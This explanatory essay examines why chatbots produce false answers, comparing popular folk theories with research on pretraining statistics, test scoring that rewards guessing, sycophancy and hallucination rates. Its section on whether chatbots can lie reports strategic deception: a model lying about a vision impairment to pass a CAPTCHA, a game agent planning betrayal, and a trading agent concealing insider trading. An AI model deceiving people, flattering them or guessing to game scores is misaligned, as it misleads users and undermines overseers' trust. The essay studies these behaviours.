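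Without an explanation, readers may well fall back on the lookup theory, and some publicity encourages them to. In *Ask Me Anything* (2026), Bareis examined company websites, statements by prominent tech figures and New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024, and concluded that these sources contributed to hype by presenting chatbots as "knowledge models". Newspapers may be less to blame than the companies. In *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen analysed three leading US dailies and found that their coverage tended to be cautious, but was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.

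None of these studies measured how often journalists blame an error on a malfunction, the training data or the user. Individual articles can still show what such explanations look like and whether the advice in them fits the stated cause.

### Causes and advice in recent coverage

In 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted praise of Hitler, and NBC ran the headline "Grok issues apology". *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* criticised such headlines for blaming a chatbot for a company's decisions. Journalists again quoted an "apology" from Grok after it generated sexualised images. The statement mentioned "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. But Grok had written it because a user asked for a "heartfelt apology", as Tech Policy Press explains in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*. Grok could not have investigated anything,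 so the statement contained no information about what went wrong.

Both incidents involved offensive output rather than factual errors, but the coverage still implied a cause. A chatbot that apologises seems to have a will of its own, as in the intent theory, while a failed safeguard suggests a fault that engineers will repair, as in the glitch theory. Under either explanation, readers can only wait for the chatbot to behave better or for a new version to fix the problem.

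ScheerPost's *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (2026) describes hallucinations as built into chatbots, but also warns that a user's "limited understanding of a news event" can produce a narrow and misleading answer. The natural precaution is to examine one's own question, which may help with a one-sided answer but less obviously with a built-in error. ScheerPost also reports on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, published in February 2026, in which chatbots gave less accurate answers to users with weaker English, less formal education or origins outside the United States. If that is right, two people who ask about the same event with equal care may not get equally good answers.

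Shao's commentary opens with an error that came from the source. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers. Shao blames such errors on a combination of flawed data, opaque training and weak checking, and adds that vague prompts make them more likely. One proposed remedy is to teach users to write more structured prompts. That would not have removed the story from the search results, but users might have caught the error by opening the page that Google cited.

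### How the OpenAI paper reached readers

In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech published *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which argues that models guess because their training and the usual tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Shao's article, published a month earlier, listed many causes of hallucination, but not tests that reward guessing. The paper gave journalists a simple new explanation and a comparison to students who guess in exams.

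ScheerPost's article shows how such an explanation can change as it reaches the public. It cites an earlier piece by Project Censored, a media watchdog, for the point that hallucinations are not "hiccups" in a chatbot's programming, and the journal Science for the point that language models "bluff". This conveys an important part of the argument, and readers who understand it will not expect a routine software update to end false answers.

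However, "built into these systems" can easily sound like "unavoidable", but according to the paper, a model can avoid a hallucination by abstaining, and test designers should stop penalising it for doing so. A reader who hears only that errors are built in may see no reason to prefer a chatbot that often says "I don't know" to one that always answers. "Bluff" also changes the meaning a little. A person who bluffs knows that the cards are bad, so the word suggests a milder form of the intent theory, although the paper attributes hallucinations to rewards and not to any wish to deceive.

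The remedy is also meant for developers. Users cannot change how a company scores its models, so even an accurate news report about the paper would not tell them which answers to check. Nobody knows yet whether the paper made good explanations more common in the press, because the samples in Zhou and colleagues' study and the study of 15 outlets both end in 2024.

### Does the wording change what readers think?

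Many critics of "hallucination" assume that human terms for AI change how people see it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 815 American participants in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most of them read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles, either about language models or about the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Half of these readers got a version in human terms, and half got the same content in neutral terms. For example, the human version included the claim that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version used the phrase "the mechanisms behind them".

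Before and after reading, participants answered questions on who is responsible for harm from AI, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The wording made little or no difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven measures and was inconclusive on five, and there was weak evidence of an effect on one, whether AI will match human teachers.

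To test whether opinions about AI are too stable to change in a single session, the researchers gave another 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI. These readers came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so reading can change at least some opinions quickly. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style, though they caution that human terms could still have an effect over months or years. The effect of the video that presented language models as companions fits this interpretation, since the video changed the message as well as the wording.

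But Hou and colleagues did not ask why chatbots make mistakes or which answers people would check. Somebody could conclude from the word "hallucination" that errors are rare lapses, and stop looking up references, without changing their views on jobs or safety testing. Researchers could test this by varying that one word in a news report and recording which of a chatbot's answers readers then verify.

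## What do researchers say causes the mistakes?

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, is a revised version of the paper that reached the public as a story about "bluffing". Like the earlier version, it traces hallucinations to training and to tests. The argument about training rests on a mathematical proof, but there is less evidence for the argument that tests give models an incentive to hallucinate.

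### Why predicting text leads to errors

During the stage of training called pretraining, a model learns to give every possible next word a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words in a statement gives the model's estimate of how likely that statement is to occur in text like its training data.

Nobody labels the statements in a model's training text as true or false. From many examples, the model learns that a date follows the words "was born on". It also learns the right date for Einstein, whose birthday appears often. When a person's birthday has never appeared, the model has still learned that some date should come next. In the first version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

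Kalai and colleagues show that language models make errors even if their training text contains no false statements. This needs proof because a program could avoid falsehoods by always replying "I don't know" or by only repeating sentences from its error-free training text. But either program would be bad at predicting new text, which is the aim of pretraining.

The proof turns the writing of statements into a sorting task. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the same source as the training text and half of them plausible falsehoods picked at random. Somebody has to decide for each one whether it is valid. Any language model can do this job, because it gives every statement a probability. If the probability is above a cut-off, the statement counts as valid, and otherwise it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues set the cut-off at 1 divided by the number of possible false statements,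 and prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − calibration gap.

The error rate is the chance that a statement the model generates is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly. The first correction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

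The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the source text. It resembles the gap between a weather forecaster's average forecast and the share of days on which it rains. Pretraining tends to close this gap, because if the model gave those statements too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability down or up would improve its predictions.

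The factor of two comes from how the pile is made up. Half of the pile is divided equally among all the possible falsehoods, so each one's share of the pile is half the cut-off. If the model wrongly accepts a falsehood, it must have given that falsehood a probability above the cut-off, so it generates the falsehood at least twice as often as the falsehood turns up in the pile. The other possible mistake is rejecting a true statement, which means the model has given that statement too little probability. If the model is well calibrated, the missing probability must be on other statements below the cut-off, nearly all of them false.

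Suppose a certain person's birthday is missing from a model's training data, and the model gives all 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. That is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the pile, so the model sorts half of the pile wrongly. Doubling one half gives 1, and subtracting 1/364 and the calibration gap, which is zero here, gives an error rate of at least 99.7%. The real error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

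### Why facts that appear once matter

A real model's training data includes some birthdays and not others. Nobody can count the missing ones directly, but researchers can estimate them with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%, because many single sightings are a sign that many species remain unseen.

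Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts without any pattern behind them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share that appears once is mainly a way to estimate how many birthdays never appear at all, and the model has to guess those. A model can therefore produce falsehoods without having seen any. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't help, because the theorem already allows for them.

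Almost every country's capital appears many times in the training text, so the share that appears only once is close to zero and the theorem predicts no minimum error rate for them. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. They also rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that they can learn.

False references, the error that misled the two students, fit this theory less well. People mention a published article on web pages, in CVs and in other articles, so few references should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here is a model badly suited to its task, because a neural network recalls titles less reliably than a database would. They don't test this. Letter counting is their better example of a poorly suited model. Language models process words in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK".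 DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Based on that share of facts alone, we would expect a rise twice as steep, but the models' calibration also worsened as the share increased, and the theorem allows fewer errors when calibration is poor.

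Miao and Kearns then reduced errors by deliberately making calibration worse. Late in training a small language model on invented biographies, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, and its false statements fell by about 40%. In two other models, repetition helped only at the start of training and reduced false statements by 8–10%. These results support the theory, though the models were far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, and the journal's reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, who proposed the theory.

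### Why guessing wins on tests

The further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant removes many hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that others persist because of how the field scores its models.

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 20% chance of being right. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better, and it would be even if the chance were one in 365. If the test also took away 3 points for each wrong answer, guessing would earn 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, and abstaining would be much better.

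If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and a guess has a chance p of being right, the guess scores p − (1 − p) × L on average. This is more than 0 when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1 point, guessing therefore raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so any guess is worth making.

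The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question, since inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than misstating how many people a lift can carry. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that tests state the penalty in the question, and they tried this on several models.

They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three rows of the table show their results, and the scores below are calculated from those rows.

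| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Points with a penalty of 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than the newer model, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting 1 point for each wrong answer reverses the ranking, and a program that answered every question with "I don't know" would then outscore both. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reported a similar pattern in an earlier comparison, where o4-mini got 75% of answers wrong and the newer model got 26% wrong. The newer model's lower accuracy doesn't seem to reflect less knowledge, since it got slightly more questions right than o4-mini when both were told to guess.

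The SimpleQA example matters because most tests don't penalise guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten evaluations that influential leaderboards used in mid-2025, covering subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses AI graders to score replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so even there an invented answer can score higher than an honest refusal.

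### How much does the theory explain?

The theorem applies to pretrained, calibrated models. The chatbots people use have been trained further, which changes their calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show that its confidence matched its accuracy closely on multiple-choice questions before this stage and less closely afterwards. The 20% in the birthday example is therefore a minimum error rate for the pretrained model, and a finished chatbot could make fewer errors by declining to answer.

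The claim about tests is plausible, but the evidence for it is less direct. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual scoring favours guessing, and developers are known to care about scores. But they did not train two copies of a model under different scoring rules and compare how often each one guessed. The two OpenAI models they compare differ in many other ways, so the comparison shows what accuracy scores leave out, not what causes guessing. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". It also released GPT-5-mini despite the model's lower accuracy score, so developers can evidently resist the incentive.

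When Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed, the models made fewer errors but also answered fewer questions correctly. A developer who adopted this safeguard would therefore drop down a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. This gives developers a reason to hesitate, though its effect on actual products is unknown.

### Ratings, familiarity and missing information

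Developers also ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. This reduces some falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But raters can't check everything, and they may prefer a confident or agreeable answer to a correct one. Training on such ratings encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when that makes its answers less accurate.

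Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this tendency in five AI assistants. They also found that, in the ratings behind such training, whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes chose a well-written answer that endorsed a mistake over a correct one. So a model that agrees with a user's false claim may have the right answer available but give the wrong one because people rewarded agreement. Kalai and colleagues point out a related weakness in AI graders, which sometimes accept long wrong answers.

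Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for causes inside a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how patterns of activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another. One group of patterns, active by default, leads the model to decline a question. Other patterns respond to familiar names and suppress the first group, so the model answers. When the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, the model declined. When they switched on the patterns for familiar names, it replied that Batkin plays chess.

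The same thing can happen without any interference. A familiar name can suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. This could explain some false references better than the number of facts seen only once does, and it suggests that a model can be wrong even when the question involves a well-known name. However, the researchers studied a small number of prompts in one model, so it is unclear what share of hallucinations begins this way.

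Other mistakes happen because the model lacks information. Kalai and colleagues imagine a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, but gets an answer about mobile phones. Nothing in the question shows that the answer is wrong. Unusual questions, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, also cause errors because they differ from the training text. Some problems, such as breaking a strong code, are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Training text also contains falsehoods, which models can repeat, and it goes out of date.

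Many chatbots can search the web to fill such gaps, but the search may find nothing useful or rank the wrong page first. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model can take in only a limited amount of retrieved text, and that its answer may not follow that text closely. In the case of the microscopic bees, Google's search worked, but the page it found was an April Fool's joke. Even with a perfect search engine, a right-or-wrong test would still reward the model for guessing when the search finds no clear answer.

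### Is hallucination inevitable?

The claim in headlines that AI hallucinations "can't be stopped" usually goes back to proofs about what computers can do in principle. Mohsin and colleagues present several of these proofs. In the simplest, they list every possible language model and every possible question. They then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's reply, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's reply, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong, however large or well trained it is. In a variation of the proof, every model is wrong infinitely often.

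This proof relies on correct answers that somebody has chosen to defeat the models, and nobody chooses the facts about birthdays or court cases that way. Mohsin and colleagues also give a more realistic example, based on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop running. A model that must answer yes or no will therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. This problem can arise in practice, because programmers ask chatbots whether a piece of code will ever finish. A third argument is that a model of limited size cannot store an unlimited number of unrelated facts.

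Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the proof about infinitely many errors but deny that it matters in practice. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million pages, and nobody will ever type one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable method, the chance of an error on the questions people ask can be made as small as anyone likes. If chatbots make mistakes often enough to bother people, the cause must be the data or the training method.

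This is a convincing reply to the proof, but it helps little with obscure facts, because "enough" data could be far more than exists. A birthday that nobody has written down will not be in any training set, and Mohsin and colleagues calculate that the number of examples a model needs grows at least in proportion to the number of unrelated facts it has to learn.

Kalai and colleagues reply more simply that a model can abstain. They describe a program with a calculator and a fixed set of questions and answers. It answers questions such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, works out sums such as 3 + 8, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, so it never hallucinates. In their view, hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models, because those have to match the whole range of human text.

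The two sides are partly talking about different things. Mohsin and colleagues assume in their proofs that a model has to produce an answer, and they write that refusing "reveals incompleteness". Kalai and colleagues don't count a refusal as an error. No system can answer every question correctly, but a system that can decline doesn't have to state falsehoods. The second point matters more to somebody deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answer. But declining too often makes a system less useful, and hardly anyone would want to use the calculator program. A useful model has to separate the answers that are good enough to give from those that aren't, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

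Abstaining may also limit scientific discovery. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that a discovery, like a hallucination, is a statement that the model has never seen. They consider statements that the evidence makes plausible but doesn't settle. If half of these are true, a model that proposes them will make about one discovery for every falsehood. In their experiments, models proposed either chemical formulas with certain properties or changes to DNA sequences, and the researchers checked the proposals against findings made after the models were trained. Models whose training data had more facts that appeared only once made more discoveries.

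This matters more now that AI systems make real discoveries, including a recent contribution to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. But it is a weaker case for inevitability than it may seem, because a scientist who proposes a wrong hypothesis misleads no one if everyone knows it is a hypothesis. Likewise, a model could label all its proposals as guesses, and the wrong ones would not be hallucinations.

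### How often do leading models guess now?

The research firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The rest are refusals and partial answers. A model that gets 60 out of 100 questions right and has a rate of 50% therefore gives 20 wrong answers, half of the remaining 40. Calculated from the SimpleQA results, the rate is 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini.

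Leading models now differ widely. In the version of the test that Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. The firm put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% in late October and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in November, both at their maximum effort settings. When GPT-6.2 Astra could not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time, while Gemini 4 Argon almost always declined to answer.

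A model can get more questions right than another and also guess more. The firm's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Combined with their hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong. An accuracy leaderboard would therefore put Opus first. OpenAI makes a similar point with small models. One that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

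Hallucination rates can also fall quickly. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower than that of the previous version, Gemini 3 Pro. Such a drop suggests that guessing isn't a fixed property of language models. The incentives have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives avoiding hallucinations a 5% weight in the firm's overall ranking of models, though accuracy on the same questions still counts for twice as much.

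Developers can build a penalty into training as well as into tests. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to give each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. An answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the reward is that score minus the square of the difference between the score and the stated confidence. For the earlier example of an answer with a 20% chance of being right, a model that claims to be certain gets an average reward of −0.6. If it states a confidence of 0.2, it averages 0.04, the highest average possible for that answer. The researchers found that this reward made the models' stated confidence much more accurate without making their answers worse.

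The theorem uses "calibration" in a different sense. There, a pretrained model is calibrated when its probabilities match the text it learned from, and matching them leads it to make up birthdays. The models in this experiment learned to match their stated confidence to their chance of being right, which warns the user when an answer is likely to be wrong, but they still give the answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could answer every question wrongly and still be perfectly calibrated, as long as it stated 0% confidence each time. They think that in many applications it may be better to withhold such answers, particularly from users who disregard the warnings.

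## Where do folk explanations agree with the research, and where do they fail?

A folk theory can be wrong about a machine and still lead to sensible behaviour. The valve theory, for example, leads people to turn the heat down at night. For chatbot users, the most important part of a theory is where it leads them to expect errors, because that determines which answers they check. The table compares six theories on this point. The autocomplete theory holds that next-word prediction explains everything the system does, including its errors. It underlies slogans such as "glorified autocomplete", which Lin attributes to journalists, critics and researchers.

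| Theory | What it gets right | What it gets wrong | Where it predicts errors | Safeguard it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Errors are more common on obscure subjects, and many chatbots can search the web | A model on its own doesn't retrieve stored answers | Where the database has nothing | Check obscure answers and trust familiar ones |
| Bad-data | Models repeat falsehoods and lack facts that nobody wrote down | Models also make errors after training on error-free text | Where the internet is wrong, biased or silent | Avoid badly documented subjects, or pick a chatbot with better data |
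| Bad-prompt | A vague request forces the model to guess what the user means | A clear request can still get an invented answer | After vague or incomplete requests | Reword the request |
| Intent | Models sometimes mislead people in pursuit of a goal | A guess needs no wish to deceive | Where the system or its maker gains from a falsehood | Look for a motive, demand honesty or stop using it |
| Glitch | Some new versions make far fewer errors | Software that runs as intended still produces false answers | Anywhere, until a repair | Report the error, try again or wait for an update |
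| Autocomplete | Developers do train models to predict the next word | The training objective doesn't set the limits of the finished system | Everywhere, and above all on tasks that need reasoning | Check everything, and keep the system away from hard problems |

The last two columns give what follows from each theory. Users may act differently, just as Bill avoided the high thermostat setting even though he believed in it.

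### Does a chatbot look things up?

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *GhostCite* that when somebody asks a language model working on its own for references, it combines real authors' names, plausible titles and well-known journals or conferences. They asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of invented references ranged from 14% for the best model to 95% for the worst.

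Yet the lookup theory makes one good prediction, that an AI system will invent more references on obscure subjects. The student who checks references only on those subjects is relying on it. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders. Of its references on major depression, which researchers have studied heavily, 6% did not exist, compared with 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which have a smaller literature.

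But a database that holds an article's record would also get the details right, including the year and the volume number. Of the 64 real references GPT-4o gave on depression, 23 contained at least one error. If the four invented references are included, about 40% of the references on the familiar subject were faulty, and the student would have accepted them all.

Repetition in the training text explains both results better. A model best reproduces what appears most often in that text, and even a well-known article's details appear less often than its title. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 274,000 references that GPT-4o produced from memory. Only 40–50% of them existed, and about 90% of the real ones were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field.

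The lookup theory comes closer to the truth when a chatbot can search the web. The product sends a query to a search engine and adds the text it finds to the user's question, and the model answers from both. Lin distinguishes three kinds of memory in such a product. Parametric memory is what training has left in the model's internal numbers. Contextual memory is the text of the current conversation, including any pages the search found. External memory is data stored outside the model, such as databases and saved user profiles. The lookup theory describes external memory fairly well, but people who hold it apply it to the whole system.

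In an experiment Lin cites, search results improved GPT-4's accuracy on FreshQA, a test of factual questions, by 33–49%. But the model can still make mistakes when it writes the answer after the search. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, models with web access continue to invent references, which is a different kind of failure from inventing them from memory. A lookup theorist expects errors when the search finds nothing, and so has little reason to doubt an answer that follows a successful search.

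### Would better data or better questions end the errors?

Bad data clearly cause some errors, and these are recognisable by their consistency. A model that has learned a common misconception gives the same wrong answer each time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* separates such errors from "confabulations", which are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details, such as the random numbers the software uses to pick each word, can change the answer. For example, a model asked to name the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D, although the instructions were identical.

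The invented birthdays were also arbitrary, since DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucination is "not purely garbage-in garbage-out", and a model can invent a birthday even if nobody has published a false one.

Half of the engineering students' comments about data blamed gaps in it. That explanation is more accurate, because a birthday can be missing from the data. A gap explains why the model lacks the answer, but not why it gives a date instead of declining, which depends on how developers train and score it. Other errors don't involve a gap, such as when a model miscounts the letters in "DEEPSEEK" even though the question contains everything it needs.

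The bad-data theory can also make people careful about the wrong subjects. Most people know that the internet is full of falsehoods about diets, politics and celebrities, so they may check a chatbot's answers on those subjects. Hardly anyone spreads lies about the publication year of a paper on shift work, so a user who worries only about misinformation may not check that date.

The bad-prompt theory best explains mistakes when a question leaves something out. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three confidently gave wrong answers, including an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A user who had mentioned the field where they saw the abbreviation might have gotten a better answer. But the theory doesn't explain mistakes on the question about Adam Kalai's birthday, which included all the necessary details and an instruction to answer only if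 the model knew.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, comes close to endorsing the bad-prompt theory for references. Naser asked ten models questions with and without a request for references. Without the request, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference, real or false. Naser concludes that invented references are "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic". This seems the wrong lesson, because a student who needs references has to ask for them, and asking is not a mistake even though it gives the model an opportunity to invent some.

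Naser also compared requests that had the same structure but asked for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work. All ten models invented a larger share of the references when asked for recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. The request for recent work is just as clear but harder to satisfy, probably because new papers have had less time to appear in the training text. Someone who blames the wording will keep rewording a request that is hard because of what it asks for.

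### Will the next version fix it?

People who hold the glitch theory wait for a fix, and newer models are sometimes better. In Naser's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini invented 11% of its references, while the older GPT-4o-mini invented 45%. But Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 57%, while its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, invented 49%, so a newer version is not a good reason to stop checking.

OpenAI's improvement doesn't look like a bug fix either, since part of it probably comes from the newer model attempting less. GPT-5-mini gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini, and fewer real ones (3,149 against 4,282). This is consistent with its tendency to decline questions on SimpleQA. Users who wanted a long reading list might have preferred the older model.

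### Can a chatbot lie?

The intent theory is the hardest of the six to judge, because researchers do report that models deceive people, and much depends on what they mean by "deceive". *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, whatever the reason. By this definition, even an invented reference is deceptive, but the paper classes it as behavioural deception, a side effect of training. In strategic deception, a system misleads somebody because this serves a goal. To establish strategic deception, a researcher needs evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the person as a way to reach it, and selected its output on that basis.

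The belief that AI systems never mislead people on purpose is hard to reconcile with several cases of deception that Shi and colleagues consider strategic. GPT-4 falsely told a person that it had a vision impairment to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, planned to betray other players. Another model, playing a stock trader, used inside information and then covered it up.

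In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) looked inside a model for the difference between lies and honest errors. They define lying as knowingly producing a falsehood to achieve some further objective. They told Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B to give false answers to questions that it normally gets right. When they switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information between words, it gave false answers only about as often as it makes ordinary errors. In this model, lying on instruction seems to depend on components that ordinary errors don't depend on. Larger models that lie without being told to might work differently.

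Guessing is enough to explain the invented birthday, which shows none of the signs of strategic deception. The model gave three different dates, which would be a poor way to conceal the real one, and it gained nothing from any of them. A model can guess in ways that raise its test scores without having the goal of scoring well. Developers can end up choosing models that guess even if none of those models represents the score, let alone the user whom a wrong date will mislead.

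Sycophancy looks more like lying, since the model may have the right answer. Shi and colleagues think most sycophancy today comes from training. They add that a model could flatter people strategically if it understood that agreement leads to good ratings, and its replies would look the same.

People who suspect a chatbot of lying look for a motive, which is reasonable when it recommends its own maker's products. But nobody has an obvious motive to falsify an obscure date or the title of a journal article, so people who hold the intent theory have little reason to check the facts that models are most likely to invent.

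### Is it only autocomplete?

People who hold the autocomplete theory are right about what developers train a model to do in pretraining, but wrong to infer from this what the finished system can't do. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares the inference to a mistake about evolution. Evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, but a person solving a maths problem isn't thinking about either. Likewise, training for prediction favoured whatever internal methods predicted well, and these may involve much more than remembering which word usually follows another. The comparison shows a gap in the argument, but we have to look at what a particular system does to learn how capable it is.

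A recent proof in mathematics is very hard to reconcile with the theory. The usual method of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, called matrices, takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n to the power of 2.81, and by 2024 researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on 24 November 2026 that this exponent is exactly 9/4. OpenAI formalized the value of the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs, but not the paper's full theorem, which also covers methods that use division. OpenAI had published the first half of the result, that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, in October, and mathematicians had already found their own proofs of that half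 before the November release.

Anyone who thinks of AI as autocomplete would expect it to fail at a problem like this, because a system that could only repeat the prevailing view in its training text would have answered 2. But OpenAI's collection of AI-generated mathematics has also contained mistakes. In October the company withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, which it had not formalized, after somebody found a sign error. People who hold the autocomplete theory are therefore right to want the work checked, even though they misjudge which problems AI can solve.

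Next-word prediction may not be essential to explaining errors. In the first version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues point out that their proof covers any program that developers fit to the overall pattern of a language, whether or not it writes one word at a time. They argue that, statistically, producing one word at a time matters no more for a model than for a human speaker, who does the same.

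Lin also stresses how much developers build around a model. GeneGPT, a system that lets a language model query genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genetics test, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. The model inside GeneGPT still predicts words, but some of those words are database queries, and the results are added to its context.

### What do experts and institutions get wrong?

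Lin lists the autocomplete theory as the first of six misconceptions about language models. The other five are that models produce the average of the internet, that they merely memorise their training data, that they remember everything (or nothing) about a user, that later training is a removable filter over a neutral core, and that they think like humans (or understand nothing at all).

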